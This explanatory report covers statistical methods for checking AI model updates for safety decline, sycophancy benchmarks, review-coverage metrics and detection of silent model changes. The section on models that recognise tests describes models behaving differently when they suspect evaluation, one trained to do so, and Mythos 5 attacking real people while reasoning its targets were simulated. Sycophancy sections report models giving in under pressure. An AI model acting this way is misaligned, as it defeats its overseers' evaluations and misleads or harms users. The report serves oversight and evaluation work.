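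Using the same prompts for both versions usually reduces the number, because some prompts are hard for any version and cancel out in the comparison. The variance then depends on $d$, the share of prompts on which one version fails and the other doesn't:

$$V = d - \delta^2$$

If the update breaks 3% of the prompts and fixes 1%, then $d$ is 4% and the company needs only about 780 prompts, each run on both versions. The reduction depends on how similar the versions are. If their failures were unrelated, $d$ would be about 11% and the company would again need about 2,200. The usual analysis is McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which the versions disagree. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the test's "exact conditional" form was noticeably worse at detecting real differences than the ordinary form.

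These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one question give the company much less information than ten different questions, and Miller found that accounting for related questions could make the margin of error three times as wide. Better grading may not help much. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

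A company that tests many categories of content should also expect false alarms. OpenAI reported 13 categories of disallowed or sensitive content for GPT-5.1. Even if nothing had changed, and assuming the categories were independent, the chance of at least one showing a significant difference at the 5% level would be about 49%. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends correcting for this when comparing several models at once. For safety tests, a simpler remedy is to retest any category that raises an alarm on new prompts before drawing a conclusion.

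If a rule blocks an update only when its decline in safety is statistically significant, a worse update is more likely to pass a smaller test. With 200 prompts per version, a company would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate only if it was at least as large as one from 5% to 13%. A safer rule approves an update only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise is below a set limit. With 2,200 prompts per version and a 2-point limit, the measured rise would have to be under about 0.7 points. An unchanged model would fail this test about one time in seven, but the rule would block more of the bad updates.

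### Small declines that add up

Even a precise test can miss a gradual decline if the company compares each update only with the previous version. Suppose the company allows each update to raise the failure rate by up to 2 points, and five updates in a row each raise it by 1.5 points. Even if the tests measure every rise exactly, all five updates pass, and the failure rate ends up 7.5 points higher than it was before the first.

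| Version | Failure rate | Rise over the previous version (limit 2 points) | Rise over the fixed baseline (cap 3 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 6.5% | 1.5: passes | 1.5: passes |
| Update 2 | 8.0% | 1.5: passes | 3.0: passes, at the cap |
| Update 3 | 9.5% | 1.5: passes | 4.5: blocked |
| Update 4 | 11.0% | 1.5: passes | 6.0: blocked |
| Update 5 | 12.5% | 1.5: passes | 7.5: blocked |

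Every update passes the first rule, but together the updates raise the failure rate by 7.5 points, more than doubling it. A 3-point cap on the total increase from the fixed baseline blocks the third update.

Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep when it occurs in a series of drug trials that each compare a new drug only with the previous one. *A victim of its own progress* proposes basing the acceptable margin partly on the original trials of the older drug against a placebo. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated the same process for medical software that learns from new data. In the simulations, simple approval rules with no guaranteed error rate regularly let performance decline. Stricter rules limited the decline and still approved most of the useful updates.

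A company should eventually replace a fixed baseline, because an old one can become too easy to beat. If an update makes the model much safer, the company should make it the new baseline once it has passed a full review. It should not make a worse version the baseline just because that version has been released.

### GPT-5.1's offline and live results

For GPT-5.1, OpenAI compared each new model with its predecessors in two ways. Offline, it gave the models difficult conversations and measured the share of answers that did not break its policies. It also measured undesired answers given to real users during an A/B test.

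| Model and subject | Predecessor's offline score | GPT-5.1's offline score | Live result against the predecessor | Confidence in the live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant, mental health | 0.944 | 0.883 | Slightly better | Low |
| Instant, emotional reliance | 0.986 | 0.945 | Worse | Low |
| Thinking, mental health | 0.466 | 0.684 | Slightly better | Low |
| Thinking, emotional reliance | 0.812 | 0.785 | Better | High |

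The predecessor of GPT-5.1 Instant in this table is the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant. Between the two, the share of unacceptable answers about mental health roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and the share on emotional reliance rose from 1.4% to 5.5%, though OpenAI described the declines as slight. A 2-point limit on declines from the October version would have blocked GPT-5.1 Instant on both subjects. Yet GPT-5.1 Instant looked like a great improvement over the August version, which had scored only 0.251 and 0.688. OpenAI published both comparisons, but not the number of prompts or margins of error for the offline scores.

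The offline and live results disagree in two of the four rows, possibly by chance. OpenAI warned that undesired answers in sensitive conversations are extremely rare and that its A/B tests are relatively small, so the live measurements have wide error bars. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 gets an unacceptable answer and an update doubles that rate. By Miller's formula, each group in the A/B test would need about 235,000 graded conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

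Chance is unlikely to explain the last row, where OpenAI had high confidence in the live improvement. The two methods also cover different conversations. OpenAI's offline tests are close to a worst case. They typically use very long conversations in which older models' replies already contain undesired behaviour, so they partly measure whether a new model can recover from those replies. With real users, the new model writes every reply and may prevent the undesired behaviour from starting.

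The offline and live results can also both be right. Suppose 1% of conversations about mental health are as hard as those in the offline test. An update raises the failure rate on these from 5.6% to 11.7%, but lowers it on the rest from 0.2% to 0.1%. The overall rate falls from about 0.25% to 0.22%, even though people in the hard conversations are worse off. A good live average therefore can't outweigh a bad offline result on severe harm. The company would need live results for the hard conversations. If the trial contains too few of them, the company should fix the model or add a safeguard before a wider release.

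The strongest case for caution was GPT-5.1 Instant's performance on emotional reliance, where both measurements pointed to a decline. OpenAI released the model, continued its live measurements, and said it was investigating and would update its safeguards where needed. It had accepted a similar risk openly, which is better than missing it, but did not say how large a decline would have stopped the launch.

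### Measuring sycophancy

A company that wants to test updates for sycophancy can now choose from many benchmarks, and the choice affects what it finds.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) measures social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image when criticism would be fair. Many of its prompts come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. A language model grades each answer for whether it validates the user, softens criticism or accepts the user's account too readily. On average, the tested models affirmed the behaviour of 42% of the people the forum had judged to be at fault. Reddit votes are an imperfect moral standard, but another test relies on them less. Researchers describe the same conflict from each person's side and count how often the model tells both that they were in the right.

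Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used the ELEPHANT benchmark to compare 57,000 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, collected through the companies' consumer apps and their APIs. Sycophancy was generally higher in the apps, but DeepSeek told both sides they were right in 43% of conflicts in its app and 82.3% through the API. An update test run only through the API may therefore give the wrong result for a chatbot app, so testers should use the product as users will receive it.

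Most of these prompts get a single reply, but *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user keeps arguing. The tests started with 100 questions that assume something false and 100 that assume a stereotype. Another language model played a confident, mistaken user and adapted each new argument to the tested model's last reply, for up to 25 turns. A grader scored how firmly the tested model held its position, from 4 (firm) to 0 (collapse, when it states the false belief as a general truth).

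| Model | False facts: collapse within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapse within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on one in five stereotype questions by the end of 25 turns, but a five-turn test would have given it a perfect score. Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position 44% of the time, compared with 22% for plain disagreement. The figures for false facts include a few questions that the model got wrong at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the grader, which may have affected its own result. The simulated user is also unusually stubborn, since few people argue for 25 turns about topics such as how traffic lights detect cars.

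*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) aims for more ordinary conversations. It has 500 scenarios about work, health, relationships and similar subjects, each with five user messages and five replies. In one, a user anxious about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating test data. A grader scores each conversation from 1 (pass) to 4 (severe failure) on sycophancy, and separately on whether the model properly acknowledges the user's feelings. The eight tested models failed between 26% and 64% of the sycophancy scenarios, and 94% of the failures that the grader cited came after the first reply. These failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers built the scenarios to keep up pressure on the model. They also made two candidates for each scenario, and if one particular model failed only one of them, they kept the one it failed.

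The second score matters when a company tries to fix sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. But its failures to acknowledge feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A company that measured only sycophancy would have counted the change as a success and released a model that acknowledged feelings less often. A more careful prompt reduced sycophancy by about half or more without this side effect, although the researchers had tuned it to their own grading rules.

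Model versions are harder to compare fairly in long conversations. Once a simulated user responds to the model, the old and new versions are in different conversations, and testers can keep only the scenario, the simulated user and the grader the same. They should count each conversation as one observation, however many replies it contains. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated their tests, the sycophancy failure rate moved by 3 to 5 points, so they couldn't enforce a 2-point limit with one run of their 390 sycophancy scenarios.

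Even 25 turns is short compared with the conversations that have caused the most concern. FIGS does not cover relationships that last for many sessions, and none of the three benchmarks tests a model that remembers months of a user's worries. A company could partly fill this gap by replaying long conversations from users who have agreed to it and having each version write the next several replies. It also should not compare scores from different benchmarks. Klem and Peters noted that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of a group of models on one test and as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

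### When users and experts disagree

In April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval in an A/B test than to its expert testers' doubts. Research since then has strengthened the case against doing so when the doubts concern flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The Decoder reported that people still consistently preferred such models. User preference is therefore a biased measure of whether an update is too flattering.

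This doesn't mean experts should always overrule users. Users are good judges of whether an answer is readable, quick or useful for their work, and a company that ignored them might well release the cold models that FIGS warns about. Experts also disagree among themselves. When people graded conversations for FIGS, their agreement on sycophancy was only 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One tester's impression is a reason to investigate, but it may not be a reliable measurement.

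If a tester thinks an update has made a model more flattering, the company can test this within a day or two. It collects an answer from each version to 40 prompts of the kind that worried the tester, then asks several experts to agree on which answer in each pair is more flattering, without telling them which version wrote it. If the versions were equally flattering, the experts would choose the new version's answer for 27 or more of the prompts only about 2% of the time. A result like that should block the release even if users like the update. If the experts can't tell the versions apart, the tester should get a chance to propose a different test, perhaps with longer conversations, before the company relies on users' opinions.

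### Models that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that a model treats test prompts as it would treat real users, but many models can now often tell the difference. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model took the situation to be a test and let that affect a real choice (cheema, 2026). The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* mainly criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

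If two versions recognise tests equally often, part of the error cancels out when the company compares them. The danger is an update that also makes the model better at recognising tests. Suppose both versions fail 10% of the time when they believe a user is real and 2% when they suspect a test. The old version suspects a test in 30% of prompts and the new one in 60%. Their measured failure rates are

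$$0.7 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 2\% = 7.6\%$$

$$0.4 \times 10\% + 0.6 \times 2\% = 5.2\%$$

The update appears to have cut failures by almost a third, though nothing has improved for real users.

A company can check whether a model hides drift by behaving differently in tests. It can rate how artificial each prompt seems, then compare the versions separately on the most and least realistic prompts. Kaplan did this and found that the drift was no smaller on the prompts that looked most like tests, though this does not rule out an effect in larger models. A developer can also adjust the model's internal activity during a test. In work that Kaplan describes, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then used this method to make it behave as it did with real users.

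When a model thinks it is being tested, its good results lose more value as evidence than its bad ones. During a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think that nothing is real. A company should therefore not dismiss an update's failure in a comparison just because the model thought it was being tested. If the update passes, the company should check that result against how the model behaves with real users.

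## Computing the share of changes reviewed

Tests protect users only if somebody runs them before the release, so a company that changes its models every week needs to know how often that happens. The chemical industry already has a formula for this. Chemical plants put changes to equipment, control software and ingredients through a safety procedure called management of change, or MOC. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2022), a guide from an American chemical engineers' safety centre, compares the changes that went through the procedure first with those that bypassed it:

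$$\text{share of changes using MOC} = \frac{\text{changes that used the procedure}}{\text{changes that used it} + \text{changes that bypassed it}}$$

Each plant's own procedure defines which changes count, so a plant with a narrow procedure can score well. The formula therefore gives a completion rate for the changes that the procedure covers. A measure of review coverage would also count the changes that it leaves out.

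### Rules for counting

The company has to settle some details in advance, or two people will compute different rates from the same change register.

The denominator for coverage should include every behaviour-affecting change that reached a user outside the company during the period. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 12* similarly calls for companies to assess all changes, "large, small, permanent and temporary". The completion rate uses the same denominator, limited to the changes in scope. An A/B test counts as a release. A staged rollout counts once, on the day the first users get it. An edit that applies to three models also counts once, but its review has to cover all three. A version that fails its review and never reaches users is not counted, but the company should list it separately as evidence that its reviews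 can stop a release.

A review isn't finished just because the tests have run. OSHA's *Detailed MOC Guidelines*, from the American workplace safety regulator, advise plants to decide which follow-up actions must be complete before a change and which can wait. For an AI model, a finished review should mean that:

- the required tests ran on the exact version that users will receive
- somebody answered every objection in writing
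- staff completed all the actions due before release
- a named person approved the result.

If engineers alter the model after testing, they need to review what changed. A change that needed a standard review but got only a light one counts toward coverage but not completion.

The cut-off is when the first outside user receives the change, regardless of the system card's date. OpenAI accepted something close to this after the GPT-4o incident, when it wrote that hands-on testing should count for more before a model reaches "any of our users". Tests for severe risks need an earlier cut-off, before staff start using the model for their own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that some recent high-profile incidents involved models that companies had not released to the public.

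Exempted changes should stay in the denominator and count as unreviewed. Otherwise a manager could reach 100% by exempting every change that had missed its review. Each exemption needs a reason, an approver and an expiry date. Expiry dates are easy to neglect. OSHA describes a plant that had trouble tracking them for its temporary changes.

A change released by the emergency route proposed earlier should count as late, since people may use it for up to 72 hours before its standard review is finished. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats approvals given after the event as a sign that haste may be creating danger. The company should also report how many emergency changes met the 72-hour deadline. It shouldn't blame staff if quick repairs lower the rate, because they might then hold back an urgent fix to protect the quarterly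 figure.

### Forty changes in a quarter

Suppose a company makes 40 changes in a quarter, all of which affect the model's behaviour, and 10 get the review they need before release. Serving changes are changes to the software and machines that run the model.

| Kind of change | Made | Reviewed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 2 | 2 |
| Updates to weights | 6 | 4 |
| Prompt edits | 12 | 3 |
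| Routing changes | 5 | 1 |
| Serving changes | 15 | 0 |
| All changes | 40 | 10 |

The completion rate depends on the review scope:

| Review scope | Calculation | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagships only | 2/2 | 100% |
| All changes to weights, including flagships | 6/8 | 75% |
| Everything | 10/40 | 25% |

Coverage is 25% whichever scope the company chooses. If ten of the serving changes had no effect on the model's answers, coverage would be 10/30, or 33%, but the company could not know that without testing them. The company should publish the breakdown as well as the total, because a missed review of a retrained model is usually more worrying than a missed review of a server adjustment.

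These rates give every change the same weight, however many people it reaches. Take only the eight changes to weights, and suppose that the two flagships reach 100 million users each, the four reviewed updates 50 million each, and the two unreviewed updates 500 million each. If each change counts in proportion to its users, the completion rate is

$$\frac{2 \times 100 + 4 \times 50}{2 \times 100 + 4 \times 50 + 2 \times 500} = \frac{400}{1{,}400} \approx 29\%$$

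The rate falls from 75% to 29% because the company missed the two updates with the largest audiences. This could easily happen in practice. A flagship may go to paying customers first, while an update to the default model reaches everybody. (The 1,400 million in the denominator is not a number of people, since someone who received three of the changes counts three times.)

The weighted rate can also hide gaps in review. An unreviewed update to a service for two million teenagers would lower it by less than 0.05 percentage points. A company that looked only at this rate could neglect a small group at high risk, so it needs the unweighted rate too.

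### How the April 2025 update would have scored

The sycophantic GPT-4o update, known to staff as HH, would probably have counted as fully reviewed, because it went through every stage that OpenAI seems to have required at the time.

The only doubt is whether the hands-on check came before the A/B test began. If it didn't, HH would have failed a strict cut-off, but for a reason that had little to do with flattery.

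If prompt edits had been in scope, the emergency prompt that OpenAI released that Sunday night would have needed a review, and OpenAI has not described one. A completion rate for those few days could therefore have counted HH, the harmful update, as reviewed and the prompt meant to repair it as unreviewed.

The rate measures whether people followed the procedure, and the procedure in April 2025 had no test for sycophancy and let good A/B results outweigh testers' doubts. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) likewise distinguishes third-party compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its application are good enough. HSE was wary of completion figures for a similar reason. In its worked example of a site that moves chemicals between ships, tanks and lorries,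 it rejected progress with the inspection schedule as an indicator, although many companies use it. It preferred to measure whether the safety-critical equipment worked.

Grading each review would help a little. CCPS suggests listing the key aspects of a properly completed review, perhaps 25, and scoring each review by the fraction it satisfies, so a review that satisfies 20 scores 0.8. An auditor could grade a random sample of an AI company's reviews this way. HH's review would have lost marks for the missing sycophancy test only if the list had included the right item, such as whether a test existed for every behaviour that the Model Spec discourages.

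### Companion measures

HSE recommends pairing a leading indicator with a lagging indicator for each safety control. The leading indicator shows whether people are doing something important, such as reviewing changes, and the lagging indicator counts the times the control failed to produce its intended result. HSE also kept its list short, leaving out two plant-change indicators even though they were important and easy to collect. Four companion measures are probably enough for model updates.

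| Measure | What to count | HH's result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden objections | Releases that went ahead despite a failed test or an unresolved objection | One, known before the full release | Falls if testers stop objecting |
| Late reviews | Required reviews that finished after the first user got the change, and the length of the delay | None or one, depending on when the hands-on check took place | Rises after genuine emergencies |
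| Exemptions | Changes released with permission to skip a required review, and exemptions past their expiry date | None known | Falls if the company narrows its scope |
| Rollbacks per release | Releases that the company withdrew because of how the model behaved, divided by all releases | One, after the harm | Falls if nobody looks for problems |

Only the first measure would have given OpenAI a useful warning about HH before the full release. It depends on someone writing the doubts down, so the company should let testers register an objection in one sentence, without proof. It should also report how many objections testers raised in total, because the number of overridden objections could fall to zero if nobody raised any, which would mean the process had got worse.

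Rollbacks are too rare to be very useful over a single quarter, and a simple comparison can be badly misleading. Suppose that one of the 10 reviewed changes and one of the 30 unreviewed changes are rolled back. The rollback rate is 10% for reviewed changes and about 3% for the rest, more likely because the company reviewed its riskiest changes than because reviews caused harm. A fairer test would use the random checks proposed earlier to compare prompt edits that got a standard review by chance with similar edits that got only a light one.

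### Indicators that others have proposed

Several groups have proposed indicators for AI developers, but none of those described below measures the share of model updates that had a safety review.

The most developed scheme is *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI. It pairs key risk indicators, which mostly measure what a model can do, with key control indicators, which measure how well the protections work. In its invented example, a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, triggers a requirement for a particular level of security, and the company must pause development if it can't meet that requirement. *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes similar "if-then" triggers. A company could follow either approach carefully without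 knowing how many of its prompt edits had skipped review.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that use AI to do AI research. One is the share of AI-generated work, such as code and analyses, that turns out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight the work received. A similar metric would suit model updates, with defects broken down by depth of review. But it takes a lot of resources to measure, and Chan and colleagues rank it as the most demanding of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies.

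*SCOR* (2025), a general framework for responsible AI, comes closer in form. It includes the share of AI systems independently audited each year, with a target of 100% for critical systems. This measure counts systems, not changes, so a chatbot that passed an audit in January would count as covered for the whole year, even if the company updated it every week.

American regulators have long had guidance for banks on managing the risks of financial models, but Bodkin and colleagues note that the 2026 revision leaves out generative AI, which makes it less useful as a source of rules. They also reviewed the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their use of AI in research, such as productivity and how often people have to intervene. Neither company has proposed a level at which these figures would trigger limits.

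If a company did publish a completion rate, outsiders would have trouble checking it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that audits of organisational safety are uncommon in AI.

### When to raise an alert, and with whom

A percentage works badly as a threshold when there are few changes. If a company misses one review out of $n$, its completion rate is $1 - 1/n$, which is below 95% whenever $n$ is less than 20. For the eight changes to weights in the example, a 95% threshold therefore allows no misses. The company could state that rule directly and raise an alert for each missed standard or full review. A percentage makes more sense for light reviews because there are many more of them.

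The levels below are starting points.

| Trigger | Who receives the alert | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| A change is live without its required standard or full review, and has no exemption or emergency approval | The change's owner, the safety lead on duty and the executive in charge of releases, within an hour | Withdrawal, or a written exemption, within 24 hours |
| Someone proposes to release a change over an unresolved objection | The chief risk officer, before release; the board's risk committee, at its next meeting | Written reasons from the person who decides |
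| Completion of light reviews falls below 95% in a month | The chief risk officer | An explanation and a date for correcting the problem |
| The same happens two months in a row, or an exemption passes its expiry date | The board's risk committee | A pause in non-urgent releases by the team responsible |

The alerts should not go only to people who want the release to go ahead. In April 2025, for example, an alert sent only to the head of ChatGPT would have gone to the person overseeing the update. The European Commission's Code of Practice divides the duties sensibly. Executives in charge of research or products are responsible for managing the risks, and another executive, who must not run those businesses, monitors how they do it. A board committee oversees both, and an internal auditor or someone in a similar role gives the board independent assurance.

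Auditors can find out why a review was missed, but they are too slow to deal with the change itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists a release without the required safety sign-offs among the events that should prompt an unscheduled audit. Even a rapid audit of this kind takes six to eight weeks, so somebody on duty needs the authority to withdraw the change at once. Companies that sign the EU Code could also use the alerts later, because they must assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own framework, and record each failure and the reason for it.

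Too many alerts are almost as bad as none, because staff soon learn to dismiss them. If the company in the example put all 40 changes in scope and required at least a standard review for each, it would get 30 alerts in a quarter, or one every three days. It could instead start with changes to weights, add prompt edits once it reliably reviews weight changes, and add serving changes last. Meanwhile, it should report coverage for all 40 changes, so that the narrow scope doesn't hide those not yet included.

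### Gaming the indicator

The simplest way for a team to improve its score is to relabel changes. If it reclassifies the two unreviewed weight updates as serving changes, the completion rate for weight changes rises from 6/8 to 6/6, or 100%. Coverage stays at 10/40, which is one reason to publish both figures. Software can also guard against relabelling by comparing the weights before and after each release and assigning the category automatically.

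Splitting and merging are harder to spot. If a team records one reviewed weight update as five reviewed changes, the rate becomes 10/12, or 83%. If it merges the two unreviewed updates into one entry, the rate becomes 6/7, or 86%. Splitting can also make each part look small enough for a light review. The company can prevent some of this by counting releases as users receive them, so that five adjustments released together count as one change.

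A stronger defence is to count user-days. Each day, the company counts the users whose version includes any change whose review is unfinished, then adds up the daily totals. An update that reaches 500 million people three days before its review is finished adds 1.5 billion user-days, however many entries the team divides it into. This measure also distinguishes a review that is a few hours late from one that never happens, which a yes-or-no count can't do.

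Staff may also be tempted to backdate approvals. For example, a manager might approve a change on Monday but date the approval to the previous Friday, when the change went out. The release software should therefore record the time of each approval automatically and lock the entry when the first user receives the change. Staff can still add a review after that, but the record will show that it was late.

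The most difficult case is a review that somebody signs on time without reading it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a check that could help, although they designed it for AI research, not releases. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can, and a team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release. An auditor could similarly ask the person who approved an update what changed, which test would have caught a problem, and what the testers disliked. This takes time, so the company could check only a few randomly chosen updates each quarter.

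Companies can also keep the completion rate out of bonuses and performance reviews, which reduces the temptation to inflate it. A manager who loses money when the rate falls has a reason to use the methods described here, or to leave an awkward change out of the register.

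## Finding changes that are missing from the count

A change that nobody enters in the register can't lower the completion rate, so coverage looks better than it is. To find such changes, an auditor needs records that don't depend on the people whose reviews the company is measuring. Inside a company, the systems that release and run the models keep such records. Outsiders have only the model's answers and whatever the company publishes.

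### Matching logs with review records

Most releases are recorded automatically, even if nobody reports them. The deployment log records which version went to which servers and when. A prompt repository stores each edit with its author and time. The routing settings, the list that links aliases to snapshots, and the system that assigns users to A/B tests usually have a change history too. The auditor should export these records directly instead of asking the team for a summary, which may omit the same changes as the register.

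The auditor then matches each log entry to a review. Written descriptions may be too vague for this, so it's safer to have software calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that was running: the weights, the full prompt, the router settings and the filters. Changing even one character changes the hash. The auditor accepts a review only if its record has the same hash as the release and an earlier time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, already identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available.

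Take the company whose register lists 40 changes in a quarter, 10 of them reviewed before release. Its logs contain 60 entries.

| Log | Entries | In the register | Duplicates, or never reached users | Missing from the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model deployments | 11 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt repository | 19 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Routing settings | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Serving software | 22 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
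| Total | 60 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The auditor finds a finished review for only one of the ten missing changes, a prompt edit. Coverage is therefore 11/50, or 22%, instead of the 25% the company reported. The completion rate for changes to weights falls from 6/8 to 6/9, or 67%, because the missing model deployment was an unreviewed retraining. Both figures change little, although the register omitted one change in five.

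An auditor can also use hashes to find reviews of the wrong version. If the company changed two of the prompt edits again between review and release, coverage drops to 9/50, or 18%. The auditor should also ask about reviews with no matching release, though some will concern versions that the company rightly decided not to release.

Logs can omit an important change or make it look routine. The old instructions that reached Grok in July 2025 came through code upstream of the chatbot, and Anthropic's load-balancing change that August would have looked like ordinary server work. The auditor also needs to check whether the model's behaviour changed during periods when the logs show nothing important.

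### Comparing a model's answers over time

The simplest way to find uncounted changes is to ask a model the same questions on two dates. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less likely to reason step by step when asked. GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task.

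Critics objected that the study confused changed behaviour with lost ability. A model that has stopped writing out its reasoning may still solve the problem with a different prompt. This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 had become less intelligent, but it matters less to an auditor, who first wants to know whether anything changed.

A test that scores answers as right or wrong will miss a change that doesn't affect the score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to test whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, regardless of whether the answers are correct. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service under test and to a reference, which can be a copy of the model that the auditor runs or the same service at an earlier date.

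The test takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). In simplified form, it then calculates

$$D = \bar{k}_{AA} + \bar{k}_{BB} - 2\,\bar{k}_{AB}$$

Here $\bar{k}_{AA}$ is the average number of matches between two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{BB}$ is the average between two answers from the service, and $\bar{k}_{AB}$ is the average between one answer from each. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and $D$ is close to zero. If the averages are 12, 14 and 9, then $D = 12 + 14 - 18 = 8$. To test whether chance could explain this value, the auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates $D$, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 8 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

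In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 250 answers per source, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts. The test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected about three in four of the altered models, which were either quantised or watermarked (made to leave a hidden statistical pattern in their text). It was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers alone. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from prompts unrelated to code.

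In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses to which programs send their requests, that offered Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers had a reliable reference copy. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from the reference, including every endpoint at Perplexity, one of the nine providers. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The differences were only moderately correlated with accuracy in coding, so they didn't always mean worse answers. These results cover the hosting market of two years ago, and they don't show how often developers alter their own closed models. Outsiders have no reference copy of those models and must rely on answers they saved earlier.

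### Cheaper tests

An audit that costs less than a dollar becomes expensive if it runs every hour on hundreds of services. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes. It uses the log probabilities that some services return, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities over time.

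Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these numbers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. With the randomness setting at its minimum, an unchanged model should keep producing both tokens, while even a slight change tends to break the tie.

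One such prompt isn't enough. If an unchanged model picks either token with equal probability, three samples will all be the same a quarter of the time. The researchers used five prompts with three samples each, and the chance of this happening on all five is $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%.

| Test | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.88 |
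| Model Equality Testing | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Tied prompts | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The detection score is the chance that a test rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The score for tied prompts was measured on a somewhat different set of models, so small gaps in the table mean little. Many of the changes were tiny, sometimes a single step of fine-tuning, which explains why Gao's test did worse here than in the simulations in Gao's paper.

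Both cheap methods found changes in real services. Log probabilities revealed 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints in a little over four months, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The tied prompts revealed eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these, in which the company had redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model. But the researchers found no usable prompts for about a fifth of the endpoints they searched, and the method can't cheaply test a reasoning model whose reasoning the service hides.

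An auditor can detect a complete model swap more easily than a small change, such as a slightly warmer personality. *KBF* (2026) describes a test for resellers that compares what models know near the limits of their knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions that its designers considered economically relevant, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

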